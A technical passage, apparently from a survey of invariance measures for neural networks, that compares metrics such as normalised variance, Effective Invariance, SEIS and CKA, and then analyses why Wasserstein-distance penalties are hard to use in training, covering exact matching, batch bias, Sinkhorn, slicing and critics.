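A third approach measures how much a network's numbers vary across the copies of an image. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, apply this to every activation, meaning any single number the network computes along the way. They arrange the values of one activation in a grid, with a row for each of $n$ images and a column for each of $m$ transformations. If $a_{ij}$ is the value for image $i$ under transformation $j$, the normalised variance is

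$$NV = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathrm{Var}_j(a_{ij})}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}_i(a_{ij})}$$

The numerator is the activation's average variance across transformed copies of an image, and the denominator is its average variance across images under one transformation. A value of 0 means the activation is invariant, and a value of 1 means that transforming an image changes the activation about as much as switching to another image does.

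The denominator corrects for the very different sizes of activations in different layers. It also makes the measure depend on the gaps between images, as the nearest-neighbour score does. In the example with images A and B, the normalised variance is 0.02 when they are far apart and 8 when they are close together.

The measure needs access to the network's internals and a finite list of transformations, but no labels. It also takes little computation, since 24 images and 24 transformations gave results within about 11% of those from 2,304 of each. But because it treats activations one at a time, it can miss patterns that exist only across a group of them.

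Quiroga and colleagues tested the normalised variance on small convolutional networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they trained the networks with wider ranges of rotations, shifts and scalings, the normalised variance fell, mostly in the later layers. An earlier measure by Goodfellow and colleagues, based on how often an activation exceeds a threshold, often gave these augmented networks lower invariance scores. Thirty networks with different random starting weights had nearly the same pattern of invariance across their layers.

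Another measure is the analysis of variance, a standard statistical test of whether an activation's average is the same under every transformation. Almost every activation was non-invariant by this test, so it couldn't be used to distinguish between networks. The test can also miss non-invariance, because the average stays the same when a transformation swaps an activation's values on two images.

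### Deviation from the average output

Kvinge and colleagues compare each copy's output with the average over all the copies. For a set of images $D$ and a group of transformations $G$, such as the eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees, their score for softmax outputs is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{softmax}} = \frac{1}{|D||G|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(gx) \,\|\, \bar{f}(x)\right), \qquad \bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

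A score of 0 means that every copy has the same output. The score requires no labels and doesn't depend on the gaps between images. It matches each output to the image that produced it, so it also detects swaps. But a constant output gets a perfect 0 too, which is probably why untrained networks scored so well.

For hidden features they use ordinary distances, divided by the average distance $M$ between the features of different images. They divide by $M$ because doubling every feature and halving the weights of the next layer doubles the distances without changing the classifier. They also argue that if the copies of a 4 form a tight cluster in one network but are mixed in with other digits in another, the first network is more invariant, even if the copies are equally far apart in both. The nearest-neighbour test is based on the same reasoning, but $M$ is an average over all classes, so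 crowding within one class affects $M$ less than it affects that test.

The choice of distance can reverse a result. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks and networks with built-in rotation equivariance on rotated digits, and both kinds were more than 98% accurate. The equivariant networks were more invariant by the softmax score and by Euclidean distance between features, but less invariant by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the feature vectors. Without the division by $M$, they were more invariant by cosine similarity too. This may be because the equivariant networks kept the copies of an image closer together, while the ordinary networks pushed different images further apart.

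The method's main limitation is that the transformations must form a group. This excludes, for example, background changes and the five rotations from 0 to 60 degrees.

### Agreement weighted by confidence

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, argue that a distance between softmax outputs misses what matters most, which is whether the network confidently gives the same answer. Their Effective Invariance score for an image is

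$$EI = \begin{cases} \sqrt{\hat{p} \cdot \hat{p}_t} & \text{if the two labels agree} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ are the largest class probabilities before and after the transformation. The network's score is the average over images. It needs only softmax outputs, with no true labels.

They illustrate the idea with two pairs of outputs in which the labels agree. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, is 0.076 for the confident pair and 0.019 for the unconfident one, so the unconfident pair is more invariant by this measure. Effective Invariance gives the opposite ranking, with 0.630 for the confident pair and 0.112 for the unconfident one. The value 0.112 can't come from the formula as printed. With the four classes in the illustration, the largest probability in each output is at least 0.25, so the score is also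 at least 0.25 whenever the labels agree. The value would fit the product of two probabilities of about 0.33 without the square root.

A more basic objection is that the score measures confidence rather than invariance. A network that gives its top class a probability of 0.6 at every angle is exactly invariant but scores 0.6, lower than the 0.89 scored by a network whose top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 as the angle changes.

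Deng and colleagues defend Effective Invariance by showing that it predicts accuracy. They tested 150 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by rotating images in quarter-turns and converting them to greyscale. On the standard validation images, the correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for Effective Invariance to rotation and −0.86 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower values mean more invariance. On three harder test sets, the correlation stayed above 0.9 for Effective Invariance but weakened to between −0.30 and 0.13 for the divergence.

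This is good evidence that Effective Invariance can help choose between networks when true labels are unavailable. It is weaker evidence that the score measures invariance better, since a score can also predict accuracy by including something else that correlates with accuracy. Confidence alone doesn't explain the result, because average confidence did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the harder sets. Deng and colleagues also warn that the relationship between Effective Invariance and accuracy may differ for networks designed to be rotation-invariant.

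### Hidden features and the choice of coordinates

Measures that use only outputs can't show which layer makes a network invariant. Measures of hidden features can, but they have a problem that softmax outputs don't. Suppose the last layer multiplies the features $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. For any invertible matrix $D$, we can replace $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ without changing a single prediction:

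$$(W D^{-1})(D h) = W h$$

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Every prediction stayed the same, but each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours, measured by cosine similarity. With a stronger distortion, 37% of images had a new closest neighbour. A nearest-neighbour test on hidden features could therefore give different scores to two networks that make the same predictions.

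Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, use a method that is less tied to individual features. They record a layer's feature maps before and after a transformation, treating each position in the image grid as a variable. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for a weighting $w_i$ of the positions before the transformation and a weighting $v_i$ of the positions after it that give results as strongly correlated as possible. It repeats this to find $r$ pairs of weightings, with correlations $\rho_i$. The two scores are

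$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i \, \frac{|\langle w_i, v_i \rangle|}{\lVert w_i \rVert \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

High correlations mean the transformation preserved the information, perhaps in new positions. If the weightings also match, the information stayed in the same positions. The method requires features laid out on a grid, but it doesn't require specifying how they should change.

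In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, augmentation raised equivariance in the deepest layer from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at nearly every depth. This is weak evidence about the transformer's predictions, because the analysis leaves out the class token, the vector that such models normally use to classify the image.

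The invariance formula has two weaknesses. First, correlations don't depend on scale and the formula drops signs, so a transformation that halved every feature and reversed its sign would score a perfect 1. Second, Lin and colleagues compress each set of features onto its own principal axes, so the printed formula compares weightings from two different coordinate systems. If a quarter-turn only moved every feature to a new position, the axes would move with them. The compressed data would be identical apart from arbitrary signs, and if the signs matched, the invariance score would be 1 when it should be low. The weightings need to be mapped back to the original grid before they are compared.

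### An information-theoretic test

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, start from a more general requirement. If a layer is equivariant, its features for an image determine its features for the rotated image, and the other way round. Normalised mutual information measures this:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(X, Y) = \frac{2\, I(X; Y)}{H(X) + H(Y)}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the features before and after the transformation, $H$ is the entropy (the average information in a variable), and $I$ is the information that $X$ and $Y$ share. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a value of 1 doesn't prove equivariance or the stricter property of invariance, since the features may have changed completely in a reversible way.

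The first test used all 65,536 possible 4-by-4 images of black and white pixels. For a filter that responds equally in all directions, the value was 1 at every quarter-turn. For a filter that detects changes from left to right, the value was 0.195 at 90 and 270 degrees. It was 1 at 180 degrees, where the filter's output only changes sign, so the test detected the sign change without it being specified in advance.

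The method fails when there are too many distinct outputs. If every image has a unique output, each output determines its partner even when the pairs are shuffled at random, so the value is always 1. Real networks nearly always give each image a unique output, so for them Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA makes a table of the similarities between every pair of images before the transformation and another after it, then measures how well the two tables match. Exact equivariance gives a CKA of 1 if the transformation only rotates or reflects the feature space.

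Augmentation usually raised the CKA of the final layer in tests on classification, fluid flow and mechanical stress, but not in tests on colourisation. CKA can also miss a loss of equivariance. When Schlesinger and colleagues shrank a feature map by discarding points, the true equivariance error rose by 62%, but CKA stayed at about 0.999.

They also compared CKA with the local equivariance error, a 2023 measure by Gruver and colleagues that tracks how features respond to very small transformations. Lower is better in both columns:

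| Network for classifying or predicting from sets of points | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The local equivariance error ranks the untrained network first and the exactly equivariant one last. It depends on an assumption made in advance about how the features should change. That assumption was wrong for the equivariant network, while the untrained network's features hardly changed. The equivariance score in SEIS has a related problem, because it falls when a rotation mixes a feature map's channels as well as moving positions, even if no information is lost.

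### Cases on which the measures disagree

Four small cases make the differences easier to compare. Each has two images of the same digit, a two-class network and two transformations, "no change" and a rotation. The numbers are the probability of the correct class before and after the rotation:

- **Swap:** 0.9 becomes 0.1 for one image, and 0.1 becomes 0.9 for the other.
- **Unsure:** one image stays at 0.6 and the other at 0.7.
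- **Crowded:** 0.99 becomes 0.97, and 0.98 becomes 0.96.
- **Constant:** both images stay at 0.9.

Manitest and ManiFool search for the point at which the label changes, so they count only the swap as a failure. SEIS needs a grid of features and can't be applied here. With only two images, mutual information can't distinguish the first three cases, which is a small version of its problem with unique outputs. The measures disagree most about the unsure network, which is exactly invariant, and the crowded one, which isn't. Effective Invariance scores the crowded network higher, while the nearest-neighbour test gives it the lowest score normally possible with two transformations.

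| Measure | Perfect value | Swap | Unsure | Crowded | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Paired distance | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Labels that change | None | Both | None | None | None |
| Nearest-neighbour test | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Depends on ties |
| Normalised variance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1, by convention |
| Deviation from average (KL) | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
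| Effective Invariance | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Normalised mutual information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undefined |

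## Why is the Wasserstein distance hard to use as a training penalty?

If a large Wasserstein distance between output distributions shows a lack of invariance, an obvious way to train for invariance is to add that distance to the loss. Wang and colleagues argued against this in 2020 on practical grounds. They called the distance between two samples "forbiddingly hard to calculate", although their samples had only 1,000 images each, and said it was also difficult to pass gradients back through it. In 2022 they tested a Wasserstein penalty anyway and attributed its unremarkable results mainly to the difficulty of calculating the distance. These objections cover several separate problems, the most serious of which has little to do with calculation.

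### The cost of an exact matching

Two samples of 1,000 outputs have 1,000! possible matchings, a number with 2,568 digits, but a solver can find the optimal one without listing them all. This problem is called linear assignment, and standard algorithms solve it exactly in at most about $n^3$ operations for samples of $n$ outputs.

The usual choice is the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm from the 1980s. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues, 2026) describes it in two phases. The algorithm starts from a table of distances $C_{ij}$ between upright output $i$ and rotated output $j$. The first phase quickly matches as many outputs as it can to nearby partners. For each leftover output, the second phase searches for the chain of reassignments that frees a partner while adding the least to the total distance.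 One search may have to go through all $n^2$ entries of the table, and there may be nearly $n$ searches, so the worst-case running time grows as $n^3$.

The algorithm also keeps a price for every row and column, such that a row's price plus a column's price never exceeds the cost where they meet. Any matching uses each row and each column once, so it must cost at least the sum of all the prices. A matching that costs exactly that much is therefore the cheapest. For the three images A, B and C from the first section, the costs are:

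| | Rotated A (0.5) | Rotated B (0.8) | Rotated C (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright A (0.9) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Upright B (0.6) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Upright C (0.1) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Let each row's price be its smallest entry and each column's price be 0. The prices add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The three smallest entries lie in different columns, so they form a matching. Its total cost is also 0.4, so no other matching can have a lower total cost. In larger tables, several rows usually have their smallest entry in the same column, and the second phase has to resolve these conflicts.

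The difficulty depends heavily on the number of outputs. The 2022 experiments used batches of 128 images, the 2020 test used 1,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

| Outputs in each sample | $n^3$ | Entries in the cost table |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.1 million | 16,384 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 50,000 | 125 trillion | 2.5 billion |

Current solvers handle the first two sizes easily. Kamenetsky (2026), in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*, ran the exact solver in SciPy, a standard Python library, on a machine with two processor cores and 2 GB of memory. It took 0.06 seconds for 1,000 points and 11.5 seconds for 8,000. These are single runs on points in a plane, so they show only the order of magnitude, but other measurements agree. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWAP*, matched 640,500 pairs of ImageNet feature vectors in batches, each solved exactly.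 Batches of 128 took about 1 millisecond each, or 4.8 seconds in total, and batches of 1,024 took about 65 milliseconds each. Yavlovich and colleagues trained a network to predict a good starting point for the solver, which cut the time for 1,024 points to 18 milliseconds. The answer is still exact because the solver corrects any bad prediction.

Exact matching takes 1 millisecond per batch, which is fast enough to use at every training step. Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST's 60,000 images for 100 passes in batches of 128, or about 47,000 steps. Matching would have added roughly 45 seconds to that run, and about 75 seconds to the CIFAR-10 run, which used 200 passes.

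Much of this was probably true in 2020 as well, since the algorithm is decades old and Kamenetsky's machine was modest. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (Fatras, Zine and colleagues, 2019) had already described how practitioners computed transport distances on small batches. For their 1,000 images, Wang and colleagues instead used a greedy shortcut, which matches each output in turn to its nearest unmatched partner. This produces a valid matching but not always the one with the smallest total distance, so it can overestimate the Wasserstein distance but never underestimate it.

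Scaling up the published times suggests that exactly matching all 50,000 outputs for the whole training set would take between a few minutes and 50 minutes. The cost table alone would fill 10 GB at four bytes per entry. Memory is less of a barrier than it was. Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, fitted problems with 4.3 billion table entries on one 80 GB graphics processor. Their method stops once its error is below a chosen tolerance, so it gives a very close approximation instead of an exact matching. Kemertas, Farahmand and Jepson (2025), in *A Truncated Newton Method for Optimal Transport*, approximately solved a problem with about a million points.

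Such methods make it feasible to measure the distance on a full dataset occasionally. Using the distance as a training penalty is much harder, because every update to the network's weights changes every output. Computing the full distance would require 100,000 new outputs and a new matching before each update, while a batch of 128 images and their copies requires 256 outputs. So in practice, a Wasserstein penalty has to use batches.

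### How fast the error shrinks with more data

A batch gives only an estimate of the distance between the full distributions. Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2021), in *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications*, cite the standard result on how slowly such estimates improve. For samples of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/d}$$

The exponent comes, roughly, from the spacing between points. If $n$ points are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each point has $1/n$ of the volume to itself, which is a small cube with sides of length $n^{-1/10}$. That length is about 0.62 for 128 points and still 0.34 for 50,000. The points of a second random sample from the same cube will fall in different places, so each has to move about this far to reach its match in the first sample.

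Halving the error in an estimated Wasserstein distance takes $2^d$ times as much data in $d$ dimensions. The logits of a ten-class network have $d = 10$, so they require 1,024 times as much. Going from a batch of 128 to a dataset of 50,000 multiplies the data by 391 but reduces the error by only 45%. Softmax outputs require 512 times as much data to halve the error, because ten probabilities that sum to 1 have only nine free dimensions.

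This rate is pessimistic because it assumes the outputs spread through all the available dimensions. A confident classifier's softmax outputs cluster near ten points, one per class. If they sat exactly on those points, the error would shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, so four times the data would halve it.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment illustrates how large the error can be. They split the features of 1,281,000 ImageNet images into two halves and looked for the matching between them with the lowest average squared distance. The best matching they found had an average squared distance of 267. If the split was random, both halves come from the same distribution, so the true distance is 0. More images would barely reduce the error because the features have 2,048 dimensions.

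### The bias of small batches

Smaller batches increased the distance further. It averaged 390 in batches of 1,024, 420 in batches of 512 and 486 in batches of 128. The distance rises because each point can only be matched within its own batch. Combining the batch matchings gives a valid matching of the whole dataset, but rarely the one with the smallest average distance, so the average batch distance can't be lower than the full distance.

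How much this matters for invariance depends on how the batches are formed. Suppose a network is perfectly invariant and gives the three images outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 at every angle. If we pick one upright image and, independently, one rotated image, the two outputs will usually come from different images. The average distance over the nine possible picks is 0.356, even though the network is already perfectly invariant. Fatras and colleagues prove more generally that a distance averaged over independent batches is not a true distance, because it can be positive between a distribution and itself. Using this average as a penalty would harm the network, because the penalty reaches 0 only if every image gets the same output.

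Using the same images in both samples removes this problem. Wang and colleagues' Wasserstein penalty did this by including both images and their transformed copies in each batch. If the network is perfectly invariant, the two sets of outputs are identical, and the distance is exactly 0 for any batch size or number of dimensions. The slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate therefore causes no estimation error at perfect invariance.

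Away from perfect invariance the bias remains, but it has a limit. Equal batches that keep each image with its copy restrict the choice of partners just as scoring each class separately did, so the same ordering holds:

$$W_1(\text{full dataset}) \;\le\; \text{average batch } W_1 \;\le\; \text{paired distance}$$

For the three images in the original example, where rotation does change the outputs, the averages are:

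| Images per batch | Average distance over all possible batches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.133 |

With one image per batch, the result is the paired distance. The higher values from small batches are a bias when estimating the distance between the full distributions, but they are an improvement when measuring invariance, because the paired distance also detects swapped outputs. A Wasserstein penalty should therefore work better with small batches than with large ones, even though statistical estimates usually improve with more samples.

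The paired distance is a plain average over images, so estimating it from a random batch introduces no such bias. The error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ regardless of the number of classes.

### Gradients through a matching

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, which gives the direction and rate at which the penalty changes as each output changes. A matching is a discrete choice, so it may seem to have no useful gradient. But the Wasserstein distance is the smallest of a finite list of costs, one for each matching, and each of those costs changes continuously with the outputs. If one matching $\sigma^*$ is strictly the cheapest, it will still be the cheapest after a small enough change. The gradient can therefore treat it as fixed:

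$$\frac{\partial W_1}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{n} \nabla_{u_i} \lVert u_i - v_{\sigma^*(i)} \rVert$$

A training step computes the outputs, passes the cost table to a solver, and then differentiates the distances between the outputs that the solver pairs. Gradients do not have to pass through the solver, so it can run on a CPU while the network runs on a GPU. Yavlovich and colleagues found that moving the data both ways between the processors took 0.25 milliseconds for 512 points.

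Two kinds of exception remain. The first is a tie between matchings. For example, moving the points 1 and 2 onto 3 and 4 has the same total cost under either matching. The tie doesn't affect the gradient, because under both matchings the cost falls at the same rate as either point moves right. In general, tied matchings can give different gradients only on a set of points with zero volume. The second exception is the kink in an absolute difference $|u - v|$ where $u = v$. Common networks have similar kinks in their activation functions and train without trouble.

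The gradient of an absolute difference also has the same size whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.0004, so with a fixed step size, an output can overshoot its partner and keep jumping back and forth. This problem isn't specific to the Wasserstein distance, since a paired penalty based on $\ell_1$ distance has it too. Fatras and colleagues also prove that gradients from random batches are correct on average for the expected distance over batches, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can minimise it.

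### Pulling the wrong outputs together

The trouble is where these gradients lead. In the three-image example, the cheapest matching pairs A with B's copy and B with A's. Suppose we train on the Wasserstein penalty alone, and that each output can move freely. Every output moves towards its partner until they meet halfway:

| Image | Upright output | Rotated output | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
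| A | 0.9 → 0.85 | 0.5 → 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 → 0.55 | 0.8 → 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The penalty is now 0 and training stops, but A and B both still change by 0.3 when rotated. B changes more than it did before, because the penalty lowered its upright output and raised its rotated output when it should have done the opposite. A paired penalty would have closed all three gaps.

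When the penalty is computed on batches, the direction in which it pushes an output depends on which other images are in the batch. In a batch of A and B, the penalty pushes B's upright output down, from 0.6 towards 0.5. In a batch of B and C, the best matching within the batch pairs B with its own copy, so the penalty pushes the same output up, towards 0.8. Fatras and colleagues list as a drawback of small batches that they connect samples that the best overall matching would not. For invariance, some of those connections are the right ones, such as B with its own copy.

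In a real network, the optimal matching can contain enough wrong pairs to matter, as a 2020 test by Wang and colleagues shows. They compared 1,000 MNIST images with copies rotated by 60 degrees, using a network trained without rotations. Pairing each image with its own copy gave a total distance of 217,968, while greedy matching gave 152,736, or 30% less. The optimal matching's total is no larger than the greedy one's, so it must pair some images with copies of other images. Networks like this one also most need a penalty, because their outputs change a lot under rotation.

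The rest of the loss limits the harm from wrong pairs. Data augmentation trains the network to label both versions of an image correctly, which keeps the outputs for different classes apart and raises the transport cost of matching a 1 with a 7. As the network improves, most of the remaining wrong pairs will be within a class. Pulling the output for one 3 towards the output for another rarely changes the predicted label, although it does nothing to keep the probabilities for either image constant. A low transport cost alone doesn't ensure that pairs share a class. In Jiang and colleagues' minimum-cost matching of ImageNet features, only 41% of partners belonged to the same class. Those were unrelated images from 1,000 classes, so the figure doesn't carry over to images and their copies, but it shows that most pairs in a minimum-cost matching can cross class boundaries.

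Measuring the Wasserstein distance within each class would prevent the worst pairs, and using the paired distance would prevent every incorrect pair. The paired distance also needs no solver. For a batch of 128, it requires 128 distances, while the Wasserstein distance requires 16,384 and a search for the best matching. The training code created each copy, so it already has the correct pairs, but a Wasserstein penalty doesn't use them. A Wasserstein penalty makes more sense when there are no pairs, for example when two cameras photographed different scenes.

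Wang and colleagues' explanation for their 2022 results is therefore incomplete. They estimated the distance with a critic, an auxiliary network, but an exact solver could have removed any error from that estimate in about a millisecond per batch. The time needed to match a batch was at most a practical obstacle, and gradients were hardly an obstacle. Better hardware cannot improve the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate, but the rate does little harm when both samples come from the same images. The wrong pairs are a fundamental problem because they follow from the definition of the distance, so a better solver would only find them more reliably.

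## Which approximations make a Wasserstein penalty usable?

Exact matching is fast enough for batches of 128 images, but its running time grows steeply with the number of outputs, so larger collections need an approximation. The three common ones are entropic smoothing, which finds a blurred version of the best matching; slicing, which replaces the problem with many one-dimensional ones; and a critic, which is a separate network that learns to estimate the distance. All three can make a Wasserstein penalty faster to compute, but none uses the known pairs of images and copies, so the penalty can still pull the wrong outputs together.

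### Entropic smoothing

An exact matching sends each output to a single partner. Entropic smoothing lets each output split its mass among several partners, and rewards it for doing so. If $P_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from upright output $i$ to rotated output $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

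while every row and every column of $P$ adds up to $1/n$. The smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the reward. The best plan always has the form $P_{ij} = a_i K_{ij} b_j$ with $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, so only the row factors $a_i$ and column factors $b_j$ are unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by correcting the rows and columns in turn:

1. Compute $K$ from the table of distances and set every $b_j$ to 1.
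2. Set $a_i = \frac{1/n}{\sum_j K_{ij} b_j}$, which makes every row total correct.
3. Set $b_j = \frac{1/n}{\sum_i K_{ij} a_i}$, which makes every column total correct but disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are nearly correct.
5. Report the transport cost $\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij}$.

For the images A, B and C from the first section, whose true distance is 0.133, the results are:

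| $\varepsilon$ | Estimated distance | A's mass sent to the copies of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.133 | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.166 | 11%, 88%, 1% |
| 1 | 0.304 | 31%, 42%, 27% |
| Very large | 0.333 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

A small $\varepsilon$ gives an accurate answer but slows the algorithm down. In this example, each round near the solution removes about a quarter of the remaining error in the totals when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but less than 0.01% of it when $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. The example is easy enough that the first round is already close. A small $\varepsilon$ can also make the entries of $K$ too small to store. In the 2020 test by Wang and colleagues, the average distance between the outputs for an image and its copy was 218. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the entry of $K$ for that distance would be $e^{-218}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0. Working with logarithms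 avoids this, but $\varepsilon$ still has to suit the scale of the outputs, which changes during training.

A large $\varepsilon$ is worse for measuring invariance, because the estimate is then positive even when the network is perfectly invariant. If the outputs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 at every angle, the estimate is 0.012 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and approaches 0.356 as $\varepsilon$ grows. As with independently drawn batches, the estimate reaches 0 only if every image gets the same output. A common correction runs the algorithm three times and subtracts half the estimate for each collection matched to itself. This gives exactly 0 for identical collections and changes the estimate for A, B and C from 0.166 to 0.146.

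NaderiAlizadeh, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sliced Wasserstein Embedding*, estimate that Sinkhorn's algorithm takes about $n^2$ operations, compared with $n^3 \log n$ for a general exact solver. This estimate leaves out the number of rounds. With 128 outputs, a hundred rounds take about 3.3 million multiplications, more than the 2.1 million given by $n^3$. The algorithm therefore saves arithmetic only on larger collections, but it suits graphics processors well because each round is just two matrix products.

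### Slicing

On a line, sorting both samples gives an optimal matching. The sliced Wasserstein distance exploits this by projecting the outputs onto many lines:

1. Choose a random direction $\theta$, a vector of length 1.
2. Project every output onto it by computing $\theta \cdot u_i$ and $\theta \cdot v_i$.
3. Sort both lists, pair them by rank and average the distances.
4. Repeat for $L$ directions and average the results.

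Suppose two upright images have outputs (0, 0) and (2, 2), and their rotated copies have (0, 2) and (2, 0). Every upright point is 2 away from every rotated one, so the true distance is 2 whichever matching we use. Four directions give the following:

| Direction | Upright, sorted | Rotated, sorted | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
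| Rising diagonal | 0, 2.83 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Falling diagonal | 0, 0 | −1.41, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Two of the four directions show no difference, and the average over all four is 0.71. Averaging over all possible directions gives 0.75. The estimate is lower than the true distance because projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it.

Slicing needs by far the least computation of these methods for large collections. Sorting takes about $n \log n$ operations per direction, so 100 directions need roughly 78 million operations for 50,000 outputs, compared with 125 trillion for a method that takes $n^3$. Slicing also doesn't require storing a table of distances. Tran, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices*, add that the error from using a sample of the data shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in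 any number of dimensions, and the error from using only $L$ directions shrinks like $1/\sqrt{L}$.

The drawback is that most random directions carry little information when there are many dimensions. Suppose a rotation shifts every output by the same vector of length 1, so that the true distance is 1. The average sliced distance is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.26 in ten and only 0.025 in a thousand, because a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to any particular shift. (Tran and colleagues' printed bound on this effect is slightly too strong. In 100 dimensions, it implies that over 98% of directions have a component smaller than 0.2 along a given line, when the true share is about 95.5%.)

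Many researchers search for informative directions, for instance by keeping only the one with the largest projected distance. Tran and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary. Suppose the data lie in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. Only the part of $\theta$ inside that subspace affects the projected distances. This part is generally shorter than $\theta$, which shrinks the sliced distance, but its direction is still uniformly random within the subspace. Averaged over directions, the sliced distance in the full space therefore equals the sliced distance in the subspace times a constant. Multiplying the penalty by one number corrects for this, and tuning the learning rate or the penalty's weight already does that. In their experiments on moving point clouds, transferring colours between pictures and generating images, the plain method with a well-chosen learning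 rate often matched or beat its more complicated successors.

This argument is about averages, but a single training step uses only a few directions. In the uniform-shift example, 100 random directions give a gradient whose cosine similarity to the correct one is about 0.94 in ten dimensions but 0.24 in a thousand. Drawing new directions at every step averages out the error over time but makes training noisier. Slicing is therefore much better suited to the outputs of a ten-class network than to those of a 1,000-class network.

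A related method uses a direction only to choose a matching, then measures how far apart the matched points are in the original space. Like any matching, this gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance instead of an underestimate. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues train their directions to keep this bound low. They use the result to summarise sets of features from images, point clouds and proteins, not as an invariance penalty.

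### Training a critic

A critic estimates the distance without matching anything. It is a function $f$ that assigns a score to each output, and the method depends on a theorem known as Kantorovich duality:

$$W_1 = \max_{\lVert f \rVert_L \le 1} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(u_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(v_i) \right)$$

The condition $\lVert f \rVert_L \le 1$ says that $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two outputs never differ by more than the distance between them. One half of the theorem is easy to see. Under any matching, the score difference within each pair is at most the distance within that pair, so the gap between the average scores can't exceed the cost of the matching. The other half says that the best critic's gap equals the cost of the best matching. For A, B and C, one such critic is:

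| Output | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | C upright | C rotated | A rotated | B upright | B rotated | A upright |
| Score | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The upright outputs have an average score of 0.167 and the rotated ones 0.033. The gap is 0.133, the same as the average distance between paired outputs in the best matching.

Wasserstein GANs, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced in 2017, made this approach popular. A GAN is a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other compares them with real ones. Wasserstein GANs use a critic for the comparison because the Wasserstein distance, unlike the KL divergence, stays informative when the distributions of real and generated images don't overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which one distribution has all its mass at 0 and the other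 has all its mass at a positive number $t$. The distance is $t$, and the critic $f(x) = -x$ attains it.

An invariance penalty can use the same training procedure, with the classifier in place of the image generator:

1. Compute the classifier's outputs for a batch of images and their transformed copies.
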